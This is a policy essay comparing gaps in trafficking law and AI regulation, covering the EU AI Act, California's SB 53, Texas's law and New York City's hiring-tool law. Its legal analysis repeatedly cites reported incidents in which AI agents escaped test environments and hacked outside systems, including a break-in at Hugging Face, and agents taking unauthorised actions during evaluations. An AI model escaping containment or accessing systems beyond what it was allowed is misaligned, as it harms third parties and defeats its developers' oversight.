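The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a Reuters account of reporting by Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked them how they test and contain their models. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says some lawyers believe the AI Act's exclusion for research means the law doesn't cover such testing.

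The lawyers have a serious argument that the Act does not cover this incident. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI was running an internal test, and the model mainly responsible was for internal use only. If the exclusion applies, it applies regardless of how much compute OpenAI used or how much harm the agents did.

Article 55 of the Act also supports a reply, since it requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The reference to development would have little effect if the Act ignored everything a company did before release. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that exception seems to be about planned trials and fits an accidental escape poorly.

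The reply works best for a model that the company later sells in Europe, because its development is then part of the history of a product the Act covers. It is weaker for a research model that is never sold. A company could keep its most capable model as an unsold research model for a long time while its staff used it every day.

### Texas and the developer's intent

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, limits its coverage by intent rather than by a compute threshold, and its main bans apply to small developers as well as large ones. Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system with the aim of encouraging suicide, violence or crime, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. Some of its bans are narrower still. For example, the ban on systems made to violate constitutional rights applies only if that was the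 developer's sole intent.

The Texas law also states that an unequal effect on a protected group is not enough by itself to prove intent to discriminate. If a hiring tool rejected women twice as often as equally qualified men, the state attorney general would need further evidence, such as an email showing that the company wanted this result.

Intent resembles the purpose element of trafficking more than the means element, but it may cause the same difficulty as the latter. The state must prove an additional fact beyond the conduct and the harm, and the best evidence may be hard to get. Trafficking prosecutors often depend on frightened witnesses who may disappear. The Texas attorney general can demand company records, which is an advantage if the company wrote down its intentions.

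An intent requirement excludes accidents and loss of control, which are among the dangers that SB 53 and the EU code try to address. When a model does something its developer never wanted, there is no intent to prove. OpenAI, for example, wanted its agents to hack targets inside a test and had tried to keep them there, so an intent requirement would not cover hacking outside the test.

Four hypothetical events would have quite different results under the three laws:

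| Event | Must the developer report it in California? | Must the developer report it in the EU? | Does Texas ban it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a frontier model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No | Probably, if the developer has signed the code | No |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and one person dies | Yes | Yes, if the Act covers the model | No |
| A frontier model's wrong medical advice kills 60 people | Probably not | Probably | No, if the advice was a mistake |
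| A hiring tool unlawfully discriminates against women | No | Probably, once the high-risk rules apply | Only if someone intended it |

### General laws as a fallback

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does not need a law on frontier models to investigate AI companies. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the FTC wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

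The FTC is using its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which works here as a fallback. If a company misled customers about how securely it contained its models, the FTC could act even if nobody was injured, and whether the model took 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP to train. It would still have to prove that the company misled or unfairly harmed consumers, so it might be unable to act on an escape that involved neither. A subpoena is not evidence that a company broke the law.

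Other general laws fit the Hugging Face incident less well. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, generally punishes people who access a computer intentionally, so OpenAI's lack of intent would be an obstacle, as it would be in Texas. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that a foreign state behind such a break-in would probably have violated the act, but Chaudhry was imagining a deliberate attack. California also requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but that duty would fall on Hugging Face, the victim.

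California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has also announced an investigation of the hack, so OpenAI may face state scrutiny even though it had no clear duty to report the incident under SB 53. But an investigation would not add the hack to the state's official record of AI accidents, a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed. The office must publish this summary from January 2027. The governor's office refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If none of them met the definition of a critical safety incident, the first summary could omit them all.

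## Has a narrow definition already weakened an AI law in practice?

New York City's law on automated hiring tools has probably lost much of its effect because employers can decide for themselves that it does not apply to them. Nobody knows how much, because employers do not have to report that decision. The city also enforced the law poorly against employers that accepted that it covered them, so the narrow definition is only part of the explanation.

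The law, Local Law 144, is a better test than the frontier-model laws because the city began enforcing it in July 2023 and outsiders have since measured the results. It applies when employers use certain software to screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion. An independent auditor must check the software for bias every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit. The employer must also tell candidates about the software at least ten business days before using it.

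The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" by dividing the rate at which the software selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. In an example from the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool selects 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.84. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, although it could still face a claim under other discrimination laws.

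### How the definition became narrower

The first version of the law, introduced in early 2020, put most of the duties on developers. It would have barred them from selling a hiring tool in the city without a recent bias audit, according to *NYC Considers Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Hiring* (2020) by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The bill covered systems that used statistical methods, from linear regression to neural networks, to automatically filter candidates and establish a preferred one. Audits would have had to consider every group that the city's discrimination law protects, including older and disabled people.

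The final statute requires audits only for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, and makes employers responsible for them. New York City (2021) defined a covered tool as one that issues a score, classification or recommendation used "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". This definition is broader than the 2020 bill's in one way, because it expressly mentions scores. Software that merely scores applicants for a recruiter might not have "automatically filtered" them under the bill. More importantly, coverage now depended on how much an employer relied on the software as well as on what the software did.

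Moving the duty from developers to employers also meant that more people had to decide whether the law covered a given product. *Hired by a Machine* (Fuchs, 2023) cites research finding that more than a third of Fortune 100 companies used the same screening product, HireVue. Under the final law, each customer decides separately whether such a product needs an audit, while under the 2020 bill one decision could have settled this for all its customers in the city.

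The statute did not explain "substantially assist or replace", so the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection did so in its rules. Software meets the test if the employer does any of the following:

- relies solely on the software's output, with no other factors considered
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgement.

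The department's first draft, in September 2022, was broader. Its third test covered software used to "overrule or modify" a conclusion, but the December draft dropped "modify", according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *New Proposed Rules for NYC's Automated Employment Decision Tools Law* (2022). If a recruiter ranks an applicant fifth, sees a good software score and moves her up to fourth, the software has modified the ranking, but it is hard to say it has overruled the recruiter.

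The department said it had changed the definition "to ensure greater focus". In the final rules, published in April 2023, it widened a different part of the definition, which covers the computing techniques that count as machine learning or AI. This makes it harder for an employer to claim that its software is too simple for the law to cover, but an employer can still say that the software is only a minor factor in its decisions.

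### How an employer could stay outside the law

Suppose an employer scores two applicants out of 100 on three criteria. It gives the software's score a weight of 30%, and the interview and work experience 35% each:

| Applicant | Software | Interview | Experience | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 70 | 76 |
| B | 50 | 75 | 75 | 67.5 |

Applicant B did better on both the interview and work experience, but A gets the job because of the software. The employer still has a good argument that the law does not apply. It considered both of those factors and gave each more weight than the software. The city could reply that the software overruled them. The employer would say that it reached no conclusion until it added up the scores, so the software had no conclusion to overrule.

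If the employer raised the software's weight to 40% and lowered the other two to 30%, the law would clearly apply, but Applicant A would still win, by 78 to 65. Few outsiders could tell which weights the employer had used, and many recruiters do not use numerical weights. When they do not, whether the software mattered most depends largely on how the employer describes its decisions.

The city's rules require an audit even if an employer uses the software only for early résumé screening and people make the final choice. If the software alone decides which résumés a recruiter sees, it meets the first test, and the employer will find it harder to argue that the law doesn't apply. An employer might try to avoid meeting that test by having someone glance at the rejected résumés, and the rules do not say how carefully that person must review them.

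### What 155 students could find

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure whether employers followed the law. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices as job seekers would. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then verified the students' findings and emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

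Of the 391 employers in the study, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Eleven had posted both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

The sample was not typical of the city's employers. Most were chosen because they had hired Cornell graduates or were leading providers of internships. The researchers also added employers from a pilot study that had looked for published audits, so the overall rate of 5% may be too high. But the students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

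It is tempting to conclude that 95% of these employers broke the law, but Wright and colleagues are careful not to. To calculate a compliance rate, they would need to know how many employers used a covered tool. For the 267 employers with jobs in the city, the rate could be almost anything:

| Employers using a covered tool | Share of the 267 | Share of those users that had posted an audit |
|---|---|---|
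| 267 | 100% | 5% |
| 147 | 55% | 10% |
| 53 | 20% | 26% |
| 14 | 5% | 100% |

The table treats every employer that posted an audit as required to post one. Its second row uses a figure from an industry survey, cited by Fuchs, in which 55% of American human-resources leaders said they used algorithmic tools. Many of those tools would not meet the city's definition, so the number of covered employers is probably lower than this figure suggests.

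An employer without a posted audit might not use such software, or might use it in a way the law doesn't cover, and neither would be a breach. It might use a covered tool but not have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might also have received a bad result and kept it private, or posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". A missing audit doesn't prove a breach or an exemption, because nobody has checked the employer's reasons. Trafficking statistics have a related problem, since a national definition affects which cases the police record.

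The employers' replies are the most direct evidence that the definition mattered. Twenty-six answered the researchers' emails, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may not have used hiring software. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City, which is a lawful way to comply and one the council might have welcomed.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Bias Laws Limited by Lack of Transparency in Tools* (2024) goes further, saying the strict definition allowed most employers to decide that the law did not apply to them. That may be true, but 23 replies from an unusual sample are not enough to show this for the whole city.

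Some employers seem to have been unsure whether the law covered their software. One posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its software was not a covered tool. Others announced that they did not rely solely on automated tools. That does not by itself exempt them, because software can also meet the second or third test.

### Audits that employers kept private

The published audits look suspiciously good, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, however, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that line. Several had clients who paid to have a covered tool audited and then declined to publish the audit.

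Wright and colleagues found one possible example. An employer had posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories but removed it before the students began their search. The employer may have stopped using the software in New York, and it did not answer the researchers' questions.

An employer breaks the law if it pays for an audit of a tool it knows is covered, uses the tool and hides the result. A wider definition would not change that employer's position. It probably hides the result for fear that a rejected applicant could sue for discrimination and use a low ratio as evidence.

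The number of public audits has grown. A month after enforcement began, the pilot study found 19 reports, five of them from software vendors that the law does not cover. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 44 reports, covering 116 audits. The two searches differed, so the increase is approximate, but 44 is still few for a city with so many large employers.

### What the state's auditors found

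In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary for employers, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department relied mainly on complaints, but these often failed to reach it. State auditors tested the system by calling 311, the city's general helpline, about hiring software, and the helpline misrouted 75% of the calls. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

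The main difficulty with complaints, which a better helpline would not solve, is that applicants usually don't know when they have something to report. The department's web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, invites people to report an employer that used a covered tool without an audit or without giving notice. But most applicants would learn about the tool from the notice, so a rejected applicant who never received one usually has no reason to suspect a violation. Even an applicant who knows about the software is unlikely to know how much weight the employer gave it.

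The department reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and identified one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, some of which concerned the bias auditor's independence, the data or the way the results were posted. Some companies may have had good answers to these concerns.

Because these companies had all published an audit, few of them could have been relying on the definition to avoid the law. The department had the documents and still missed most of the potential problems. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. A broader definition of a covered tool would not have prevented this part of the failure.

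The sources disagree about whether the department had to wait for complaints. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller's office concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. The department blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints, which supports the Comptroller's conclusion. Even so, the department may lack the power to force an unwilling employer to hand over evidence.

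The department told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is not very reassuring, given how few complaints it received and how little its own review found. The department agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations fully and one partly, including those on handling complaints better and reviewing published audits more thoroughly.

DLA Piper expects that employers may now face stricter enforcement, but law firms and consultants that sell compliance help have a reason to say so. Timko and Schmidt explain that the department declined to research why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding breaches without them. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the auditors found. These refusals are most likely to benefit employers that have never published anything.

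### How much was the definition's fault?

The narrow definition and employers' freedom to decide for themselves whether the law covers them are separate problems. If every employer that used hiring software had to tell the city how it used the software and why it considered itself exempt, the department could check those claims without any change to the definition. Some employers would still decide wrongly under a broader definition, and nobody would notice if they could keep applying it privately.

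The two problems make each other worse, though. If the law simply covered, for example, any software that scores or ranks applicants, a former employee or the vendor's customer list might be enough to show that an employer was covered. Under the current rules, someone would also have to prove how much the software mattered to the employer's decisions. Wright and colleagues therefore recommend basing coverage on the software's purpose, whatever the employer says about its use. They accept that the present rule may encourage employers to rely less on automated scores, which would be a benefit.

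Low penalties are probably a smaller problem than they first appear. A violation costs between $500 and $1,500 a day, so one that lasted all year could in theory cost $547,500. The total could be higher, because the law does not make clear whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant. A $547,500 fine is small for a large bank, but it is enough to make most employers pay for an audit if they expected the city to catch them.

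An employer that is unlikely to be caught faces a much lower expected penalty. If it had a one-in-a-hundred chance of paying the full $547,500, its expected cost would be about $5,500 a year. It might consider publishing a poor audit riskier, because a discrimination lawsuit could cost more. However, Wright and colleagues cite a hiring-software case that a federal agency settled for $365,000, less than the city's theoretical maximum penalty for a year.

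Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who has written a book about AI in hiring, told SHRM, an association for human-resources professionals, that the law was "absolutely toothless". She blamed the wide discretion it gives employers. That fits the Cornell study, but the state's audit suggests that the law would have been weak even with a clear definition. If the city fixed only the definition, more employers would have to publish audits, but the department would still miss the faults in most of them. Better enforcement would catch more of those faults, but without a clearer definition the city would still struggle to prove that the law covered employers that published no audit.

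The sources don't allow a more precise division of the blame because they don't show how many employers use hiring software or how much weight those employers give it. An official survey could find this out more easily than students searching websites. In *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the New York City Council ordered a study of how such tools affect employees. If the researchers also ask employers how they use the tools, the study could supply some of the missing numbers.

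### Is it too soon to judge the frontier-model laws?

California's SB 53 has applied only since January 2026. In November the Carnegie Endowment still described the state as just beginning implementation, with decisions to make about which companies such policies should cover and how officials should sort incident reports. A small number of enforcement actions would therefore be weak evidence about the law's scope. Trafficking convictions also seem to be more common in countries whose laws have been in force longer.

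The Hugging Face break-in is an exception. The state attributed the missing report to the law's threshold, not to a new or understaffed office. A more experienced office would have had to apply the same text, so the missing report is evidence that the law's scope is narrow, though it is only one incident.

SB 53 could also produce null compliance. If a company publishes no safety framework, the public may be unable to tell whether it is breaking the law or has never trained a frontier model. This uncertainty should be easier to resolve than in New York City, because a developer can calculate its training compute and an investigator can check the figure against the developer's records, while a software score's influence on a recruiter may leave no record.

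In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine providers for breaking them until August 2026. Four months is too short for a serious investigation to reach a penalty, so the newness of this power is enough to explain why there has been little enforcement so far. The Commission reportedly plans to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, which may be the first good test of the Act's scope. The Act's coverage will be the reason if the companies avoid penalties because it excludes research, but not if the Commission finds that the Act applies and cannot prove a breach.

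In 2024, Colorado's legislature passed a law regulating the use of AI in employment decisions, but replaced it before enforcement began. Even if the replacement covers fewer systems, there are no enforcement figures from the original law to compare it with.

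## How far does the comparison between trafficking law and AI law hold?

The comparison holds better for how narrow laws come about than for how much they weaken enforcement. Narrow definitions seem to explain only a small part of the shortage of trafficking convictions. They could matter more for enforcing frontier AI laws, because regulators deal with a few known companies instead of many hidden offenders.

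The argument from trafficking law to AI law has four steps:

1. Lawmakers set out to deal with a broad problem, such as the exploitation of people or serious harm from powerful AI.
2. They write a legal test that covers only part of it.
3. Some cases they meant to reach fall outside the test, and no other law fully deals with them.
4. The authorities therefore enforce less than they would if the test matched the purpose.

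Nobody appears to have published this argument in full, so the step from one field to the other is an inference.

For trafficking, all four steps are true in some countries, although the worldwide loss is probably only a few per cent of convictions. For AI, there is good evidence that the tests are narrow and miss powerful models and serious incidents. The evidence of lost enforcement is weaker, consisting mainly of one break-in that OpenAI did not have to report and a New York City hiring law that officials also enforced badly.

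### Is there a common definition to fall short of?

A trafficking law is narrow if it leaves out any of the conduct described in Article 3 of the Protocol, because the Protocol's 185 parties have agreed to criminalise all of it. AI law has no binding worldwide standard for judging national laws in this way. The closest equivalents are a recommendation from the OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, and a treaty from the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation that also monitors trafficking laws.

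The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has nearly the same definition of an AI system as the EU's AI Act. The OECD revised the definition in November 2023, partly to make clear that it covers generative AI. Governments that adhere to the recommendation make a political commitment to its principles but not a legal one, so they can lawfully define AI more narrowly.

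The Council of Europe's treaty (2024) adopts this definition almost word for word. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), which helps interpret the treaty but does not settle its meaning, allows governments to make the definition more specific in their own law "without limiting its scope". That looks like the minimum that Article 3 sets for trafficking. However, the definition settles only what counts as AI, and nobody disputes that a large language model does. The treaty does not decide which models need special safety rules or which incidents developers must report.

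The treaty also gives governments a lot of freedom in how they regulate private companies. They must apply it to AI used by public authorities and by companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, governments must "address" the risks, either by applying the treaty's principles or by taking other appropriate measures. According to the explanatory report, these measures can include voluntary ones. A country that joined could probably keep a 10^26 FLOP threshold for safety reports, as long as it still recognised smaller models as AI and addressed their risks in some way.

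| | Palermo Protocol | Council of Europe AI convention | OECD recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it define? | The crime of trafficking | An AI system | An AI system |
| Is it binding? | Yes | Yes, on parties once it takes effect | No |
| What must states do? | Criminalise all the conduct in Article 3 | Apply it to public bodies and address risks from private companies | Nothing, legally |
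| May national definitions be narrower? | No | No, according to the explanatory report | Yes |

The convention excludes national defence and does not require governments to apply it to national security activities. It also excludes research on AI that is not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The EU's AI Act has no provision as clear as this exception for tests that go wrong. If escaped agents broke into a company's systems and read people's private data, a government could hardly rely on the treaty's research exclusion to avoid responding, but the duty to respond would fall on the government rather than the developer.

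The Dutch government's treaty database lists 21 signatories to the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification (Overheid.nl). The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them by Council of Europe members (Stoyanova, 2025). The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards those three. The EU has also declared that it will apply the treaty to private companies through the AI Act, so critics could not easily use the treaty to show that the Act is too narrow.

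The comparison is weaker because no treaty sets a minimum for AI laws. California's legislature knew that smaller companies' models might become dangerous and left most of them out, so a defender of SB 53 can say that it covers what legislators wanted it to cover, and there is no agreed standard to settle whether it should cover more. But the lack of a minimum may also help gaps in AI laws persist. Gallagher argues that outside bodies have partly made up for the Protocol's weak supervision. Those bodies can compare a trafficking law with an agreed text, which nobody can do for SB 53.

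In many countries, the lack of binding duties is a more basic problem than narrow definitions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers 19 countries and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier developer by the paper's measure. Only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the study legally required developers to evaluate their models.

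### Mistakes and bargains

Silver thinks most of the gaps for child victims are drafting mistakes, but British ministers defended their travel requirement against repeated criticism. The best-documented gaps in AI law mostly look deliberate. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who blames industry lobbying for the broad exceptions to the AI Act's high-risk category.

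The Council of Europe's treaty also became narrower during negotiations. Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University, compared the published drafts. The early drafts covered AI used by public or private actors and included specific rights, such as human review. The July 2023 draft no longer covered private actors directly and left out most of the specific rights. Governments negotiated in confidence, so the drafts do not show who asked for the changes.

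AI companies lobby legislatures, and they have the expertise to know which wording would exempt them. Traffickers do not lobby, although employers who profit from cheap labour might. A company that asked for a gap in a law will also defend it when someone tries to close it, whereas Comoros could correct its rule on child victims without opposition from any legitimate interest group. This is a reason to expect gaps in AI laws to be larger and last longer than gaps in trafficking laws.

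Companies do sometimes ask for wider laws. Anthropic wants a lower compute threshold, and OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. It is unclear whether OpenAI would support the particular changes that would have made the law cover its own incident.

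### More to prove and less to count

Every additional fact that the authorities must prove gives a case another way to fail. If a prosecutor has an 80% chance of proving each element of a crime, and the chances are independent, a case with three elements succeeds about 51% of the time and a case with four about 41%. In real cases the chances are not independent, because one good witness may prove several elements, but an extra element still cannot make a case easier to prove.

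Some AI laws have this problem. California, for instance, must establish both deception and increased catastrophic risk before a model's deceptive behaviour is reportable.

A compute threshold is much easier to prove than harm, provided that regulators can get the developer's records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that all three jurisdictions it examined relied on figures that developers reported themselves. The comparison with trafficking law is therefore closer for AI laws' tests of harm than for their compute thresholds.

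Definitions also determine what is counted in official statistics in both fields, and omissions may do more harm in AI. The Carnegie Endowment explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks so that governments can write better rules later. If the law's definition excludes an incident, legislators lose evidence that the definition is too narrow.

### Clear lines and vague words

A developer can plan a training run to stay just below 10^26 FLOP. Coercion has no numerical threshold, so a trafficker who avoids violence can't be sure of staying outside the definition. A court may still decide that debts and threats were enough.

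Companies have often redesigned products to stay outside a legal category. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, call this "avoision", conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. In 2001, for example, Chrysler designed a car to count as a light truck under American environmental rules, which were less strict for trucks. Light trucks were subject to an import tax, so the company imported the vehicles as passenger cars, then removed the rear seats. When the EU regulated genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar plants that the rules did not cover.

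The seed example is close to what a developer could do with distillation. A developer could also stay under a threshold by using more compute when the model answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing threshold laws and found that none imposes a duty based on that compute.

So far there is little evidence that AI companies are doing this to avoid the law. Yew and colleagues found few documented examples under the AI Act, which was still new when they wrote. The Claude models below 10^26 FLOP are not good examples either, since Anthropic disclosed them and wants the threshold lowered. The savings may also be too small to motivate companies. Yew and colleagues cite an estimate that complying with the Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, less than 1% of the cost of a $100 million training run. A frontier developer would have more reason to avoid scrutiny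 or liability than paperwork.

A law that uses vague terms is harder to avoid than one that uses precise terms only if someone other than the people it regulates applies those terms. A judge decides whether a trafficker used coercion, but employers in New York City decide for themselves whether hiring software "substantially" assists their decisions, and the vagueness has probably helped them. Replacing a FLOP threshold with a phrase such as "dangerous capabilities" could make an AI law easier to avoid if developers applied the phrase in private.

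### A few known developers

Trafficking police have to find offenders who are hiding, whereas AI regulators can already name most of the companies that train frontier models. This difference changes how much gaps in a law's coverage matter relative to other possible failures.

Take the invented country with 1,000 trafficking cases, where police detect one in ten and prosecutors win 30% of those. Now suppose that the 1,000 cases are breaches of AI rules, and that regulators detect nine in ten because there are so few companies to watch:

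| Share of cases detected | Successful cases if the law covers 80% | Successful cases if the law covers all |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 30 |
| 20% | 48 | 60 |
| 90% | 216 | 270 |
| 100% | 240 | 300 |

As detection improves, a legislature gains more by widening the definition instead, because the narrow law loses a fifth of the possible successes in every row of the table. When police detected only 10% of cases, doubling detection gained more than full coverage. But when regulators already detect 90%, perfect detection adds 24 successes and full coverage adds 54.

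Ninety per cent is probably too high. Regulators may know where a company's office is without knowing what its models have done. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI traced it to an OpenAI test. Still, testers can find such behaviour when they look for it. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 cases of agents taking unauthorised action in ten evaluation runs.

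A fifth of cases also means something different in the two fields. In trafficking it is many separate crimes, each with its own victims, while in frontier AI it could be one developer out of five, whose model might have hundreds of millions of users. Schwab and colleagues point out that every system built on a model inherits that model's capabilities. For example, whether an image model will produce sexual images of children depends largely on its training data and safety training.

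Suppose 300 companies build products on a model whose developer is exempt. A regulator could try to make each company add its own safeguards, but none of them controls how the developer trained the model. A duty on the developer could deal with the problem for all 300 at once. One exempt developer may therefore do more to weaken an AI law than hundreds of uncovered cases do to weaken a trafficking law, though exempting a start-up whose model nobody uses would do very little harm.

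### Duties that come before harm

Gaps are more serious in laws meant to prevent harm than in laws that punish it afterwards. If the main trafficking law does not apply, prosecutors may be able to charge forced labour instead, even years later. A missed safety test is harder to make up for, because testing a model after it has helped someone release a dangerous virus is too late, and suing the developer would be a poor substitute.

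Failures of AI laws are also harder to detect from enforcement figures than failures of trafficking laws. Thousands of trafficking victims and few convictions are a sign that something is wrong. If no one has been fined under an AI law, the law might be failing, or every developer might be obeying it. A more useful measure would be the share of the most capable models that have had risk assessments published, including models the law does not cover.

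Many AI rules, however, apply only once someone acts. In the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, prohibitions concerned what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what AI systems can do. Prohibitions on what people do with AI are more like trafficking offences, and fallback laws can do more to fill the gaps in them.

### What companies do without being told

Companies sometimes do what a law requires even when it does not cover them. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, although California did not require a report, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's voluntary code. Traffickers do not volunteer to comply in this way, so a gap in an AI law may do less harm than the comparison suggests.

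Rules in one place may also improve behaviour elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement over how much the EU's rules do this. One side argues that the safety measures in the EU code apply to the model itself, and that making a different model for each market would be expensive, so companies that sign the code will use the same measures everywhere. The other side replies that companies can easily give Europeans full documentation and everyone else the minimum. Both could be right, in which case Americans might benefit from safety work done for Europe without ever seeing the results.

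Voluntary compliance is least reliable when the results are embarrassing. Some New York employers paid for bias audits and then declined to publish them, although the law required it. An exempt developer would have no duty to publish a worrying test result and at least as much reason to withhold it.

### Would better enforcement help more than better wording?

Reluctant witnesses, lack of money and untrained police seem to have weakened enforcement of trafficking laws more than narrow definitions did. If the same holds for AI laws, legislators should focus less on FLOP thresholds and more on hiring inspectors.

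Some evidence from AI law supports this too. New York City's officials missed most of the potential violations even at companies that had published audits. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the bodies set up to evaluate AI had the power to act on their findings. A wider definition would give such bodies more models to examine without increasing their power to act.

But inspectors cannot enforce a duty that the law does not impose. In the case of the housekeeper in the American South, an officer recognised the crime, but the state's trafficking law did not cover labour. To receive a report from OpenAI, California's Office of Emergency Services needed a law that required one rather than more staff.

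Definitions and enforcement capacity can also affect each other. Gallagher writes that before 2000, most countries had already outlawed many of the practices now called trafficking but almost never used those laws. The Protocol then led to new laws, institutions and international scrutiny. The disuse of the older laws supports the view that coverage alone achieves little, but what followed the Protocol suggests that an agreed definition can attract the attention and money that enforcement needs. Gallagher's account cannot separate the effect of the definition from that of the political campaign around it.

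The case for putting enforcement capacity first is strong for trafficking and for software used in hiring, where officials have many possible offenders to watch and little idea what most of them are doing. It is weaker for frontier models, which have only a handful of leading developers. If a compute threshold exempts one of them, hiring more inspectors will not bring that developer under the law.

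## Which drafting methods keep a definition from losing its reach?

A legislature can write a definition so that the law can later cover a new form of exploitation or an otherwise exempt developer. Trafficking and AI laws already do this in several ways, most of which leave part of the decision to a court, a regulator or an outside reviewer so that they can respond to cases the legislature did not foresee.

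### Open lists

The words "at a minimum" allow the Protocol's list of exploitative purposes to cover purposes it doesn't name, but they don't extend the list in a national law. Mozambique's main trafficking article leaves out organ removal, and a prosecutor there cannot use the treaty's wording to add it.

A national list can also be open-ended. Moldova's ends with a clause covering any compelled activity that violates fundamental rights, so courts can apply it to schemes that nobody foresaw. But people cannot easily tell in advance what the clause forbids, which is a serious fault in a law that carries prison sentences.

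Open-ended wording is less risky in a duty to plan or report, where a developer that misread it might write an unnecessary report. California's definition of catastrophic risk has a closed list of three things a model might do, so it leaves out a chatbot whose wrong advice on drug doses kills 60 patients. If the list ended with "or other conduct of comparable danger", those deaths could count, and the law's minimum for casualties or damage would still exclude small accidents. The EU's voluntary code takes roughly this approach, because developers who follow it are expected to look for risks beyond the four it names.

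### Requiring less proof in the gravest cases

Article 3(c) drops the means element when the victim is a child. If a prosecutor has an independent 80% chance of proving each element, going from three elements to two raises the chance of winning from about 51% to 64%, though the real gain is unknown. The prosecutor has to prove the victim's age instead, but a birth certificate is usually easier to find than a witness to a threat.

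California's requirement of death or injury is a similar obstacle to AI incident reports. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte, drops that requirement for unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and for loss of control of the model. Both count as critical safety incidents even if nobody is hurt. Under that wording, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in if at least one of the models involved took more than 10^26 FLOP to train.

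The July bill also adds cyber weapons to California's list of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. California's definition probably excludes a gang's step-by-step use of a model to attack a port. Under the July bill, that attack might count if the model gave the gang help with a cyber weapon and that help was not publicly available.

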